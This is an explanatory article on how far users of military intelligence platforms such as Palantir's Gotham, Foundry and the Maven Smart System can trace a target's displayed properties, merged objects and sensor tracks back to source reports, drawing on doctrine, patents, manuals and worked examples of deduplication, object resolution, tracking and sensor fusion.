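# Drill-Down to Source Reporting in Military Intelligence Platforms

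## Object-centric platforms and the path from a target to its sources

A military intelligence platform is software that gathers reports, images, intercepts and sensor feeds from many systems and lets users work with them in one place. Two well-known examples are Gotham and the Maven Smart System, both made by the American company Palantir. Users mostly look at objects, which are records that each represent one real-world thing, such as a person, building, vehicle or event. Someone who selects a building on the map sees its name, its supposed use and perhaps a label marking it as a threat, but does not at first see the intelligence reports behind those details.

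Drill-down means clicking from a displayed object or value to the records behind it. It matters most to a reviewer, anyone who must check or approve a proposed target they did not build. A reviewer will naturally want to reach the source report, which is the intelligence report, image, video or intercept that the information first came from. How close they can get depends on how the platform stores facts, and that storage reflects a change in how US intelligence agencies file what they know.

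### From documents to objects

*Transforming Defense Analysis* (Johnston, Wright and colleagues, 2015) describes the older arrangement from inside the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence agency. Intelligence went out through separate channels for each type of sensor, and each organization kept its own repository, sometimes with its own names for the same places. An analyst who wanted everything known about one airfield had to know which repositories to search and what each called it. The DIA officials estimated that analysts spent at least 70 to 80 percent of their hours searching and compiling. With roughly 1,400 data sources available, analysts spot-checked the ones they thought relevant and tended to pick those that agreed with what they already believed. These are the agency's own estimates, in an article arguing for reform, but the complaint is plausible.

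The remedy was object-based production, in which the agencies would create one object for each person, place or thing of interest and use it as a "bucket" for all the intelligence that anyone produced about it. Johnston and colleagues explained this with a baseball team. Each player gets an object with a picture, a height and a position played, and the stadium, the bats and the team bus get objects too. Producers then report news and statistics to the objects, and relationships between objects make up larger groupings such as the infield. The stated aim was to bring information together across agencies, so that analysts would spend less time looking for it and would stop mistaking a failed search for a gap in knowledge. The DIA officials described object-based production as a way of working and said it was not a tool. In 2015 it depended on a shared cloud system that the agencies had not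 finished.

Under the plan, the agencies meant to "atomize" data by giving each fact about an object its own classification, so that the system could assemble a view of the object for each user from the facts that user had permission to see. In a report, a statement appears alongside its qualifications, such as that the source was second-hand or that the visit took place last spring. A separate fact keeps those qualifications only if someone copies them across or preserves a working link to the report. Analysts used to have the report open already, but in the new system they can drill down to it only if someone has built a way to reach it.

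Palantir's vocabulary follows the same idea. The definitions here agree with Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs*, a documentation page of July 2026 that a large language model drafted and Palantir's engineers reviewed. A property is one attribute of an object, such as its name, function or location. A link is a connection between two objects, for instance between a building and the unit that occupies it. The ontology is the schema that says which types of object, property and link a platform can hold. (Palantir uses the word more widely, to take in the actions that users may perform on objects and the security rules around them.)

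The objects are built from datasets, which are typically tables. Connectors bring data into these datasets from outside systems, and pieces of code that Palantir calls transforms clean and combine the tables. The ontology turns each row of a finished table into an object and each column into a property, so a building on the screen corresponds to a row, and its function to one cell of that row. Palantir states that Foundry tracks how every dataset was produced, including the logic used. That history runs from table to table, and it leads to a particular intelligence report only if the table also includes the report's identifier or someone has linked the building to the report as a second object.

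### Gotham, Foundry and the Maven Smart System

Gotham is Palantir's product for defense, intelligence and police work. According to a service definition for British government buyers (Palantir, 2024), it turns structured and unstructured data into objects with properties and relationships, which users can search, map and chart. Users can also open an object, edit its properties and view the history of changes. The objects are stored in RevDB, which Palantir describes in its introduction to Gotham's programming interface as an object database with a dynamic ontology. The datasets and transforms just described belong to Foundry, the company's general data platform, which has customers from health care to manufacturing. Another product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), adds language models. According to the service definition, Gotham incorporates Foundry and uses its capabilities.

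Maven is the name of both a program and a piece of software. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to label drone imagery by machine. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, the program includes models that recognize targets in imagery, while the Maven Smart System (MSS) is the platform on which people see those models' output alongside many other feeds. A detection is a model output that places an object of some class at a location in an image or feed. It can therefore reach an MSS screen from a model outside MSS. In March 2026, when US forces were already using MSS for strikes on Iran, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that it would become a program of record, which brings stable long-term funding. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026),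 a Reuters story, first reported his letter.

Most of Palantir's public documentation on tracing data concerns Foundry, and it applies to Maven only to the extent that Maven runs on Foundry. The best official source on what Maven runs on is the redacted *Justification Review Document for Limited Sources Justification* (2023), which justifies buying from Palantir without competition. Poulson (2023) reported its publication in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*. In the document, Army Contracting Command wrote that Palantir had customized its proprietary "Palantir Platform (PT-PG-CLOUD)" and built MSS on it. In the legible parts, the Army does not explain "PT-PG-CLOUD" or mention Gotham or Foundry. Palantir used the same umbrella name in unpublished documents that CSIS read, writing that "MSS is powered by the Palantir Platform".

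Palantir titled its 2024 service definition "Palantir Platform: Gotham", so the name "Palantir Platform" covers Gotham, which incorporates Foundry. The unpublished documents also describe Maven Logic, a no-code tool for building functions that use language models, and Maven Agent Studio, a tool for building assistants. Palantir's public documentation describes AIP Logic in almost the same words as Maven Logic, and it includes an AIP Agent Studio that the company has since renamed. The Maven tools look like the AIP tools under different names, and AIP works on top of the Foundry ontology.

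Only a weaker source, MSS Training Hub, names Foundry outright. Its *Software Engineer Specialist Manual*, a March 2026 draft under a US Army Europe and Africa heading, describes MSS as a platform built on Palantir Foundry, and the companion *Glossary* (2026) translates general data terms into Foundry and Maven equivalents. Both are marked as unofficial drafts and hosted on a non-government website, so they add a little support but would not be enough on their own. Taken together, the sources make it likely that Maven uses a customized form of Foundry's tools for data and objects. A page of Foundry documentation therefore describes something Maven's builders could have used, but does not show that they did.

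### What a target reviewer has to check

Under US joint doctrine, each potential target has an electronic target folder, which *Joint Targeting* (Department of Defense, 2018) defines as a set of web pages and links holding the intelligence, planning and legal information about one entity. *Target Development Standards* (Joint Staff, 2016) specifies the contents. For a facility, the name and a code for its function come from the Modernized Integrated Database, a shared military register. If the register's coordinates miss the facility, an analyst must derive new ones from a ranked list of imagery sources and cite the method. A written functional characterization describes what the entity does. The serial numbers of source documents must be entered in the database, but including the documents themselves in the folder is optional. A folder could therefore meet the standard without containing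 the source report, and the reviewer would have to retrieve it from elsewhere.

Vetting and validation are separate checks. In vetting, intelligence agencies help to check whether the target's function has been described correctly, for example whether the ammunition store really is one. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* adds that a folder needs statements on collateral damage and on the intelligence a strike would gain or lose before vetting begins. The Department of Defense makes vetting optional, for targets that the commander considers at high risk of being mischaracterized or of also having a civilian use. The agencies' answers clarify the uncertainty but do not limit the commander's authority to strike. In validation, a board or similar body checks that the target serves the commander's objectives and that engaging it would comply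 with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Compliance depends on the building being what the folder says it is, so a board member who cannot trace the stated function to its evidence is relying on whoever entered it. During execution, staff check again that the target is accurately located and still contributes to the objectives, and forces must positively identify it from observation.

### Where a click can end

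Clicking a displayed value may open the original report or sensor data, an extract of it, a record naming the source, or only a processing step. A single object can contain all four. The building below and its data are invented.

| Property | Value on screen | Origin | What the click opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Coordinates to the nearest meter | An analyst measured them on a satellite image | The image, with the point marked |
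| Function | Ammunition storage | An analyst took it from a report of an interview | One sentence copied from the report |
| Name | Harbor Road Depot | It arrived in a bulk import from a register of facilities | A record giving the register's name and the import date |
| Threat label | High | A formula combines the function, nearby vehicle counts and the distance to friendly troops | A diagram of the datasets and the formula |

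With the image open, the reviewer can see how old it is and whether the point falls on the right roof. This is the only one of the four values the reviewer can check against the evidence itself.

The copied sentence can be accurate and still mislead the reviewer about how much it supports. For example, the next sentence of the report, which nobody copied, might give the date of the source's last visit as two years ago. A working link from the extract to the full report would solve this, provided the reviewer has permission to open the report and time to read it.

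The reviewer can at least see from the record for the name whom to ask, but not what the register contains or how its keepers learned the name. That gap may be harmless for a name. If the building's function had been imported the same way, the reviewer would know that some database classed the building as an ammunition store, but not why.

The threat label is unusual because it has no source report. A formula rated the building a high threat. The reviewer can inspect the formula and may find it sensible, but the evidence lies in the inputs, and each input needs its own drill-down. One input is the building's function, which is based on the two-year-old visit. The label therefore depends partly on that visit, but the diagram doesn't show this.

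A vendor could describe any of these four endings as traceable. Palantir wrote in the Gotham service definition that every piece of data is "tethered to its original data source". That description would fit both an image that opens at one click and the bare record naming a register. The same sentence goes on to mention access restrictions on individual attributes, so the tether is also used to control who may see the data, not only to help a reader check a claim.

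### What the public evidence can prove

Contract documents and doctrine show what the Pentagon bought and what its rules require. The fielded screens are not public, but there are three kinds of incomplete evidence about what happens when a user clicks on them.

Documentation and patents show what Palantir offers or has designed. The company left its targeting applications out of the 2024 service definition and invited readers to contact it about them. Its brochure *Target Workbench* (2023) says that users of that targeting application can attach detections, photographs and documents to a target, with the usual disclaimer that actual results may vary. The brochure is good evidence that Palantir offered this function, but not that any military unit requires its analysts to attach anything. A patent is weaker evidence still, since a company can patent a design and never ship it.

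In an official demonstration, the interface performs particular tasks on material the presenter chose. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, presented Maven at a Palantir event in March 2026. From the Pentagon's public demonstrations, CSIS could describe how a user selects a detected target, compares the available strike assets and orders the strike. Some demonstrations show future capabilities, and CSIS treats Palantir's 2023 video of AIP for defense as one of these. If a presenter never clicks through to a source, viewers cannot tell whether doing so would have worked.

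Press reporting can reveal facts that neither the company nor the Pentagon has published, as Reuters did with Feinberg's letter. CSIS cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson for the figure of 179 data sources feeding US Central Command's version of MSS in 2024. But reporters often depend on the vendor for information about the software itself. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026), written for the defense publisher Janes, is based on conversations with Palantir representatives and a demonstration in London. When Defense News covered a $480 million Maven contract in May 2024, Palantir's head of defense growth declined to confirm which military systems MSS connects to. Without that list, outsiders cannot determine which repositories a click on a Maven object could reach.

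## Properties and merged entities in Gotham

In the invented example, the only thing behind the name "Harbor Road Depot" was a record giving a register and a date. The real counterpart in Gotham is the data source record, which links a property value to the data source it came from and to the rules on who may see it. Palantir's *Back-End Application Overview*, a page of Gotham help text from 2013, explains why Gotham needs this record. An object's data is all in its properties, and these can come from different places. In Palantir's example, a person called Mike Fikri has a phone number from one data source and an email address from another, so Gotham has to record the source of each.

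How much a reviewer learns from such a record depends on what counts as one data source. Palantir wrote that analysts typically import a handful of files at a time, whereas administrators import in bulk, sometimes a whole database or file system. If the data source is a single interview report, which Gotham would usually import as a document that users can open, the record leads the reviewer almost all the way to the source reporting. If it is a whole database, the record is no more help than the depot's register, and the reviewer still has to find the right entry and the evidence behind it.

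### One name from three sources

Several data sources often give the same value. Palantir addressed this in US patent 11,789,904, *Approaches for managing object data*, granted in October 2023. The patent describes a generic "data platform system" that Palantir may never have built, but the data source records it describes closely match those in Gotham's help text, so it is a reasonable guide to how Gotham might handle repeated values.

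The design consists of an integration system, which takes in outside data, and a data platform, which holds the objects users work with. Suppose an interview report, a register of facilities and a planning spreadsheet all give one building's name as "Harbor Road Depot", and the same group of users is allowed to see all three.

1. The integration system takes in each copy of the name separately. Palantir calls each copy a fragment, so there are now three fragments with identical text.
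2. Each fragment gets a data source record. The record identifies the object, property and fragment concerned, the data source, and the list of users who may see the fragment.
3. The system calculates a hash for each fragment, which is a number computed from its content. Identical text always produces the same hash, so all three fragments have the same one.
4. The system looks for fragments that share both a hash and an access list. All three do, so it merges them into a single record and imports that record into the data platform.

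If the register were restricted to a smaller group, its fragment would have a different access list, and the system would keep a second record for the same name. A different spelling, such as "Harbour Road Depot", would also prevent a merge because it would have a different hash.

With one record in place of three, the reviewer would probably see the name once, perhaps with no sign that it came from three sources. Palantir associates the merged record with the hash and the access list, while the identifiers of the three data sources belong to the fragments in the integration system. Palantir states in one sentence of the patent that users and administrators can inspect the provenance of the merged fragments to find the original data source of each. It does not specify whether they would do this by clicking on the building's name or through a separate tool for managing imports. The difference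 matters because a reviewer may have no reason to open an import tool and may not have access to one.

"Original" also has a narrow meaning here. It refers to the data source from which the system took the fragment, which need not be where the information began. In the example, the reviewer who inspects the provenance finds an interview report, a register and a spreadsheet, and may reasonably take this as three sources agreeing. But if the register's keepers copied the name from the interview report, and the spreadsheet's author copied it from the register, all three entries depend on what one person said in one interview. The software cannot use the hashes to distinguish copied text from independently written text, so the reviewer would have to open all three sources and find out where the name in each one came from.

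Exact matching may even favor copies over independent reports. Three people who independently hear the name of a foreign depot are likely to spell or translate it slightly differently, so their versions would stay separate. Copied and pasted names would match because every character is preserved. This applies less to values chosen from a fixed list, such as a code for a building's function, because independent sources would then match exactly too.

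The same design determines what happens when a source is removed. Suppose the agency that issued the interview report withdraws it because the person interviewed made things up. The integration system deletes the report's fragment and checks whether any other fragments support the merged record. Two others do, so it takes no further action, and the name stays on the building. The system sends the data platform a request to delete the record only when the last fragment is gone.

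This rule is sensible if the sources are independent, because a register entry should not disappear when someone withdraws a report that agreed with it. In the copied case, however, the name remains after its only evidence is withdrawn, and nothing on the building needs to change. The consequences could be serious if the value were "ammunition storage" instead of a name. Palantir's automatic checks require every fragment to have a matching record in the data platform and every record there to have at least one fragment, and the system can log an error if either condition fails. Those checks would catch a software fault, but they would not flag the withdrawn report, because two fragments remain.

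### What a program gets when it asks for a property

Military users may view Gotham's objects through other applications, which fetch them through Gotham's programming interface. A drill-down in such an application can only show what the interface supplies. Palantir's *Get object properties*, which documents the request for an object's properties, gives an example reply describing a man called John Smith, aged 37. Each of his two properties has an identifier, a type and a value, but no source.

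An example can omit optional fields, so the reply may still include a source field. Palantir promises the "full property details", but explains the phrase only by saying that the reply includes the property's ID as well as its value. The reply can also include security details, which the example omits and which might indirectly help a program tell sources apart. A review screen built from the published example alone could not show a user where the age came from.

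An application may also be able to get source documents from files attached to Gotham objects. Palantir's *Get object media* documents a request that lists these files, and its example returns a single image with an identifier, title, description, size and file type. A program could use this request to offer the reviewer a scanned report attached to Harbor Road Depot. But the file is attached to the building as a whole, and the example has no field connecting it to a particular property. If the building has six attached files, the reviewer has to read them to find out which one, if any, supports the claim that it stores ammunition. Palantir also labels the request a preview that it may change or remove, so a developer could not rely on it long term.

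### The lineage graph in Foundry

Foundry instead uses a lineage graph, a diagram of the datasets and processing steps that feed a type of object. Palantir's *Application reference* lists it among the tools for exploring where data originates. In Palantir's training exercise *The Ontology in Data Lineage*, the student starts from a single aircraft, N101NN, and selects "Explore data lineage" from a menu. The resulting graph has a node for aircraft in general. The student can add linked types such as airlines, see which shared key connects the two, and open a list of individual aircraft.

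In a second exercise, *Exploring your Object and Link Types in Data Lineage*, the student opens one flight alert, selects the same menu item and expands a graph of object types, datasets and other components. Both exercises start from one object but show the history of its type, so any other aircraft should lead to the same graph. On a map of buildings, Harbor Road Depot and the school across the street would also share a graph, even if one building's function came from a two-year-old interview and the other's from a survey last week.

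The graph works well for values like the depot's threat label, which is calculated with the same formula for every building, but it is much less useful for a fact that someone took from a report.

Foundry makes each object from a row, so a patient reviewer could open the dataset behind the building type and search for the depot's key by hand. The matching row would mostly repeat what is already on the screen. Going back another step requires the previous dataset to have the same key. If a transform has combined several rows into one, as it must to count nearby vehicles, no single earlier row corresponds to the value.

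Neither exercise includes a click from a value to the row it came from. The Gotham records come closer because they cover single values, but Palantir describes them as leading to a data source and does not mention rows. The patent mentions an "import key" that helps distinguish one copy of a value from another. Software could perhaps use this key to find the original row, but Palantir describes no such use. Public documentation therefore supports tracing a value to its data source in Gotham and an object type to its datasets in Foundry, but it does not establish that a user of either product can trace a single value to a single source row.

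### What police and immigration users could open

Police forces and immigration agencies also use Palantir's software, and public records requests have made some of their manuals public. Motherboard's *Revealed* reported on a Gotham manual for police that the outlet obtained through such a request. These manuals describe real deployments, so they are better evidence than a patent, although a military version may differ.

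The clearest official statement concerns FALCON-SA, a search and analysis system at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the FALCON Search & Analysis System* (2012) states that users can "review source documents for specific data points in the system" and see a complete history of additions and edits, including who made each change and when. ICE's *FALCON Operations*, a contract document, covers Palantir licenses for FALCON, and the privacy group EPIC lists FALCON among the systems that ICE hired Palantir to build or maintain. FALCON-SA's graphs and edit histories closely resemble those described in Gotham's help text.

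This is the strongest public evidence that a Palantir deployment has let users go from a single value to a document. DHS gave no screenshots and did not say how many clicks this took. The department was answering a question about how it keeps its data accurate, so it had a reason to present the system favorably. Still, the claim is specific and comes from the department that ran the system, not the vendor.

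The documents that users reached were probably FALCON's own copies. DHS described an index of every word in the database, with references to where the corresponding records were stored in FALCON. For data from routine sources, the software regularly scanned the outside database and copied any additions, changes and deletions, generally at least every 48 hours. An agent could therefore see a copy that was up to two days out of date. Users had separate access to the source databases and could compare the copy with the original. DHS said that it trained them to verify information before basing an arrest on it.

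Files that users uploaded themselves did not receive such updates. The uploader had to correct any errors, or a supervisor or administrator did if the uploader no longer had access. ICE policy required a supervisor to approve each upload, which had to include the source's name and category, the retrieval date and any case number. A later reader could then see how old the information was and whom to ask about it.

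GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, seems to have had a similar mixture. An internal wiki page lists the data sources in the agency's Palantir installation by how they arrive. Some resynchronize automatically. Analysts brought in data from others, including the surveillance system XKEYSCORE, with a helper tool, and imported one set of reports by hand. The page does not show what users saw when they clicked on a property, but it suggests that a reviewer could find automatically updated and hand-copied material in the same system. A hand-copied report may remain unchanged after its publisher corrects the original.

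FALCON followed deletions in source systems more closely than the patent's example did. DHS wrote that when a source system deleted a record, the record was no longer available in a user's charts. This keeps users from seeing a withdrawn record, but it would not remove a copy of that record stored in another system.

Gotham's general help text is less specific about how users reach a source. According to Palantir's *Front-End Application Overview*, double-clicking an object on a graph opens it in the Browser application, where users can read its dossier. A separate Data Sources application lets them search the data sources available across the organization. Palantir does not describe a way to click from a property in the dossier to its entry in Data Sources. FALCON's users evidently had some way of doing this, so the overview may simply omit it.

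In a guide for searching the records of the Los Angeles police and sheriff's departments, Palantir uses "Drill Down" for an option that narrows a chart to a smaller set of objects, such as from all entities to organizations. A menu option with that name is therefore not evidence that the software opens source reports.

Once someone exports a result from the platform, readers can no longer click through to its sources. ICE users could place a chart in PowerPoint with a supervisor's approval, but the source records stayed in the platform. A police training sheet, Cook County's *Create a FaceCard*, ends with exporting a summary of a person to Microsoft Word, ready to attach to an email. Anyone who receives a slide or Word file would have to check its contents in the platform or ask someone with access.

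### Combining two objects into one

Two systems often hold separate records of the same building. Gotham's users can merge objects judged to be the same real-world thing, a process called object resolution. The reviewer then sees one building with the properties of both records. If the judgment was wrong, a drill-down that works correctly can still lead from a claim about one building to an accurate report about another.

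Palantir's *Object resolution basics* illustrates the process with example identifiers, or keys, shortened here to their last six digits. A user combines objects 111111 and 222222. The combined object keeps 111111 as its canonical key, which programs use to refer to it. Gotham also creates a new key, 333333, which Palantir calls the winner key. The name is misleading because the key comes from neither original object. Gotham uses the winner key to store values that users write after the merge.

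| Step | Canonical key | Winner key | Other keys | Where new values go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111111 before any merge | 111111 | 111111 | None | 111111 |
| Combine with 222222 | 111111 | 333333 | 222222 | 333333 |
| Combine with 444444 | 111111 | 555555 | 222222, 333333, 444444 | 555555 |
| Separate 222222: the combined object | 111111 | 555555 | 333333, 444444 | 555555 |
| Separate 222222: the separated object | 222222 | 222222 | None | 222222 |

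Keeping the new values apart makes it possible to undo a merge, because values simply copied into one record could not be separated again. Palantir states that each original object retains its own history, where updates to it continue to accumulate. When 222222 is unmerged, it can therefore keep everything its source system ever supplied.

Values written between the merge and the separation are harder to assign to the right object. Suppose 111111 is Harbor Road Depot and 222222 is a nearby fertilizer warehouse, which an analyst has wrongly taken for the same building. After the merge, another analyst reads a report about the warehouse and enters "20 guards" on the combined object, which Gotham stores under 333333. Later, after the merge with 444444, somebody notices the mistake and separates the warehouse. In Palantir's example, 333333 stays on the list belonging to 111111. Unless someone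 intervenes, the guards would therefore appear to stay with the depot, even though the report placed them at the warehouse.

Palantir says that values written to a combined object "can later be partitioned to any of the constituents", but it does not say who decides which value goes where, or whether the software prompts the user to choose. The person undoing the merge may not be the one who entered the guards, and the value doesn't show which building it describes. They would need the source report to decide, and may have to guess if the data source record leads only to the name of a database.

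### Why someone combined them

For a reviewer who doubts a merge, Palantir's *Get resolution metadata* request returns only three fields: the canonical key, the winner key and a list of the other keys. The response does not show who combined the objects, when or why. It also omits the order of merges, because after a second merge Gotham puts all the earlier keys in one list. If that list contained 222222, 333333 and 444444, the reviewer could not tell from it alone that the first merge produced 333333 and that the other two were original objects.

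Gotham may record elsewhere who performed a merge and when. Palantir's help text says that Gotham stores a history of each change to an object, and a merge would seem to be such a change. The reason for the merge is less likely to be available, since users may never have entered one.

According to the Los Angeles guide, an officer combines records by first selecting several that may describe the same suspect and opening a chart of the values they share. The guide recommends starting with unique numbers, such as a Social Security or driver's license number. Palantir advises that records with the same name, date of birth and license number are "probably for the same person". The officer reads the records to make sure, then right-clicks and selects Resolve. Finally, the officer chooses a name for the combined record, which by default is the longest one. The guide requires officers to type a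 purpose before searching for a person, but its steps for combining records do not include entering a reason.

Cook County's training sheet gives a more mechanical procedure. Users move all the search results onto the graph, open a resolution tool and resolve by name, date of birth and Social Security number, selecting all three. They then repeat the process with another identifying number. Fixed criteria like these let a later reader guess why two records were merged. For buildings, unless both sources use the same facility number, an analyst may have to rely on a similar name and nearby coordinates, which is weaker evidence in a dense city.

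*Resolving Database Entity Information* (McGrew and Cohen, 2018), a Palantir patent application with a first version from 2007, proposed a more informative screen. Before completing an import, the user sees a table listing each new entity, the existing entity it matched and the criteria used to match them. One row pairs the imported "Samir Hamnett" with an existing "Sami Hamnett". If the pairing looks wrong, the user can tick a box to undo it.

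The criteria can vary widely in strength. McGrew and Cohen write that a match on seven criteria justifies strong confidence, whereas two records for a "Jane Smith" with different addresses, phone numbers and birth dates are probably different people. They also offer a "no conflicts" setting, under which two records can match on address even if one of them has no address. A nearly empty record would pass easily under this setting because it contains little that could conflict. Users can also take a quicker route by selecting two entities that seem to be the same and clicking Resolve.

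The user can therefore see the reasons for a merge on this screen while making it, and can save the criteria under a name and apply them to the next import. McGrew and Cohen do not describe a link from the finished object back to those criteria. Without one, someone reviewing the object months later could not tell whether the merge rested on seven matching details or two.

Recording the reason for a merge is not technically difficult. DHS wrote that when an ICE user published a chart in FALCON, other users could see which links that person had made and why. Those were links between objects, not merges, but a merge could include the same kind of explanation. Without one, a reviewer would have to use the keys to find the original objects, compare their properties and judge again whether they describe the same building. Gotham preserves the separate histories that make this possible, although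 Palantir's public documentation does not show whether an ordinary user can open them side by side.

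## A track built from sensor observations

One position with one data source record may be enough for a building, but a truck leaving Harbor Road Depot can produce a new position every second. Gotham keeps such positions in a separate store called Geotime, so a reviewer who clicks on the truck's path follows a different chain of records from the one behind the depot's name. Public information about Geotime comes from Palantir's documentation, not from any military deployment.

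### Observations and tracks

Palantir's *Observation basics* defines an observation as the smallest unit of data that Geotime can store, describing something at one time and place. One GPS report from a cargo ship is an observation, which can include the ship's name and flag as well as its position. A track is a collection of observations of the same entity over some period, such as all the position reports from one flight between San Francisco and New York.

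Each observation has four identifiers that together identify its track. Palantir's *Write observations* lists them as the source system, the collection, the observation specification and the track. The specification is a schema that administrators write to match the incoming data. It covers static properties, such as a plane's tail number, which should stay the same along a track, and live properties, such as its heading, which change often.

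The source system identifier may identify only the pipeline that processed the data, not the sensor that collected it. Palantir's *Add a geotemporal series output* describes a source system in Foundry's version of the same model as a grouping of position feeds. By default, Foundry puts all the position feeds from one pipeline into one source system. If a pipeline combines feeds from three drones and a radar, a reviewer might learn the pipeline's name but not which of the four detected the truck.

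The track identifier raises a different problem, because a person or software has to decide which observations belong together. Where the data has no lasting identifier, Palantir's *Data modeling* suggests making one, for example by joining a flight's number, origin, destination and date, and warns that conflicting identifiers lead to poor maps or incorrect data. A truck seen from a drone has no flight details to join and, unlike an airliner, does not broadcast an identity. Its track identifier usually comes from tracking software, which has inferred that the truck in one frame is the same truck as in the previous frame.

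### What a search of the history returns

A program can ask Gotham where something has been. Palantir's *Search observation histories* documents this request, which is another one the company labels a preview. The example reply contains one track with two observations ten minutes apart. Each observation has the four identifiers, a longitude and latitude, a time, a name, and two empty lists, one for static properties and one for live properties. The reply lists positions but doesn't include or link to any radar return or video frame.

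Administrators write the specification themselves, so they could add such a link by including a video's identifier and frame number as live properties and having a review screen use them to open the right frame. Palantir's pages do not mention a ready-made property for this. Foundry does have an optional label for the type of observation, such as "GPS ping" or "manual report", which would at least let a reviewer distinguish a machine's measurement from something a person typed in.

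The search also has two time filters that are easy to confuse. One selects tracks by the time of their latest observation, and the other sets how much of each track's history is returned. If a program omits the second, Gotham returns the past seven days of history. With that default, if the truck is moving today but visited the depot ten days ago, the reviewer would see a current track without the visit and might not realize that the search returned only a week of history.

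### Links between tracks and objects

A track is separate from the object it describes, so a user or program has to link the truck's track to the truck. Palantir's *Link track to object* explains that Gotham gives each a pointer to the other, so a reviewer can in principle go from either one to the other. The request contains only their identifiers and a successful reply is empty, so, as with merges, neither has a field for who made the link, why, or how sure they were.

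An analyst can also link two tracks without being certain that they come from the same object. Palantir's *Observation linking basics* gives the example of a user who links two tracks that follow the same route from New York to London within two days, though the user is not certain that one plane made both trips. Palantir writes that such a link probably means the tracks come from the same object "or bear non-trivial similarities". A reviewer cannot tell from the link which of these the analyst meant.

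Linking is at least more cautious than object resolution, since Gotham keeps both tracks and creates no third record. If track A is linked to track B, and B to track C, Gotham does not link A to C, and removing one link does not affect the others. But a user who clicks from the depot's truck to its track, then to a similar track from the day before, then to a third, may still conclude that one truck made all three journeys, even though the links between the tracks may rest only on resemblance.

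### How a tracker turns detections into a track

The most consequential decisions usually happen before the data reaches Gotham. *OGC Testbed-16 Full Motion Video to Moving Features Engineering Report* (Beaufays, Stanbridge and Smith, 2021) describes a tracker in detail for the Open Geospatial Consortium, a standards body for location data. The tracker is a proof of concept, and military trackers may be more elaborate, but any tracker working from separate detections has to solve the same problem. The report's tracker receives a set of detections for each video frame and processes them as follows.

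1. Every detection in the first frame starts a track. So does any later detection that fits no existing track.
2. For each track, the tracker uses the object's speed and direction to predict its next position.
3. It looks for a detection within a set radius of that prediction and adds it to the track. If several detections could belong to several tracks, it chooses the pairing with the smallest total distance between predicted and detected positions.
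4. If a track gets no new detection for some time, the tracker closes it.

The third step is association, which can go wrong without leaving a visible trace. Suppose the truck from the depot is behind a delivery van on a straight road. The tracker predicts that the truck will be at 0 meters and the van at 10. The next detections are at 6 and 9 meters. Matching the truck to the detection at 6 and the van to the one at 9 gives a total distance of 7 meters, while the opposite pairing gives 13, so the tracker chooses the first. That choice is wrong if the van braked and the truck overtook it. The "truck" track then follows the van, perhaps to somebody's house, and both lines still look smooth on the map.

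Beaufays and colleagues suggest using color, class and the detector's confidence to settle such cases, when the detections include them. They also describe keeping a track open for a while when detections are missing, since the object may have passed under a bridge. The tracker can search a wider area to allow for a turn or a change of speed, but they warn that widening the area increases the risk of mixing up two tracks.

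Next, the tracker may discard short, jittery tracks made of a few detections, since many are false. Beaufays and colleagues then smooth the remaining tracks and fill in the gaps with a weighted average that pulls the line towards the next known positions. The finished track can therefore include positions where no sensor detected the truck. Other trackers filter each new measurement as it arrives by averaging it with the predicted position, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error.

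### Combining two sensors

The same kind of average can combine position estimates from two sensors watching one vehicle, a process called track fusion. In an invented example, a drone's camera locates the truck with a typical error of 10 meters, and a ground receiver locates its radio with a typical error of 30 meters. If the errors are independent, the best weight for each estimate is proportional to one divided by the square of its typical error.

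- The camera gets 1/100 and the receiver 1/900. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.
- The fused position is 0.9 times the camera's position plus 0.1 times the receiver's.
- The error of the fused position is the square root of 1 / (1/100 + 1/900), which is the square root of 90, or about 9.5 meters.

The fused position is slightly better than the camera's alone. But if the receiver was actually picking up the radio of another vehicle 200 meters away, the fused position moves towards that vehicle by 0.1 × 200 = 20 meters. This is more than twice the stated error and could be enough to put the truck outside the wrong building. The stated error is still 9.5 meters, because the formula uses only the two sensors' expected errors, not the distance between their measurements.

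A well-designed tracker would compare the measurements before combining them. If both sensors had detected the same truck, the typical gap between the measured positions would be the square root of 10² + 30², or about 32 meters. A gap of 200 meters is more than six times that, so a tracker that rejects anything over three times would not combine the measurements. The check is weaker in traffic, where a measurement from a different vehicle 60 meters away would pass and move the fused position by only 6 meters, well inside the stated error.

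That small shift could still hide a serious mistake, because the receiver may be the only source for the vehicle's identity even though it has little influence on the position. If analysts associate the radio with an armed group, the fused track combines an accurate position for one truck with the identity of another. The coordinates would still match the truck in the video, so checking them alone would not reveal the error.

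To notice the mistake, the reviewer would need to get behind the fused track.

| What the reviewer opens | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The fused track | One smooth line with a stated error of 9.5 meters |
| A list of contributing sensors | That two sensors supplied data, which may look like agreement |
| Each sensor's own track, at matching times | Two positions 200 meters apart |
| The video and the radio intercept | Whether both sensors were following the same truck |

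The separate tracks would be enough to show that something was wrong, but not always why. A truck moving at 20 meters per second covers 200 meters in ten seconds, so a ten-second error in one sensor's clock would produce the same gap between two tracks of a single truck. The reviewer would need the video, the intercept and the original times to determine whether there were two trucks or a clock error.

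Access to the separate tracks depends on where the data was fused. Gotham could hold both tracks and the links between them. If another system fused the data and sent only the result, Gotham would have only the fused positions, and its source system identifier might name the fusion software. Foundry's data model slightly favours a single track. According to Palantir's *Types of geospatial and geotemporal data*, an object type can have only one property that refers to a series of positions, and that property can hold only one value. A builder with two sensors would have to fuse their data, choose one sensor, or create extra objects for the individual tracks. This may also affect Gotham's users, since Palantir recommends this format for data that will appear on Gaia, Gotham's map application.

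### What the standards can carry

Sensor and tracker message formats limit what any platform can show later. Video formats can carry a lot of detail. The Motion Imagery Standards Board, which sets American military standards for video, covers moving-target detections in its standard ST 0903. *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags*, from ImpleoTV, a company that makes software for such video, lists fields including the source sensor, an identifier for the imagery, the frame number, the corners of a box around the target and a confidence level. With these fields and the stored video, software could open the exact frame and outline the truck.

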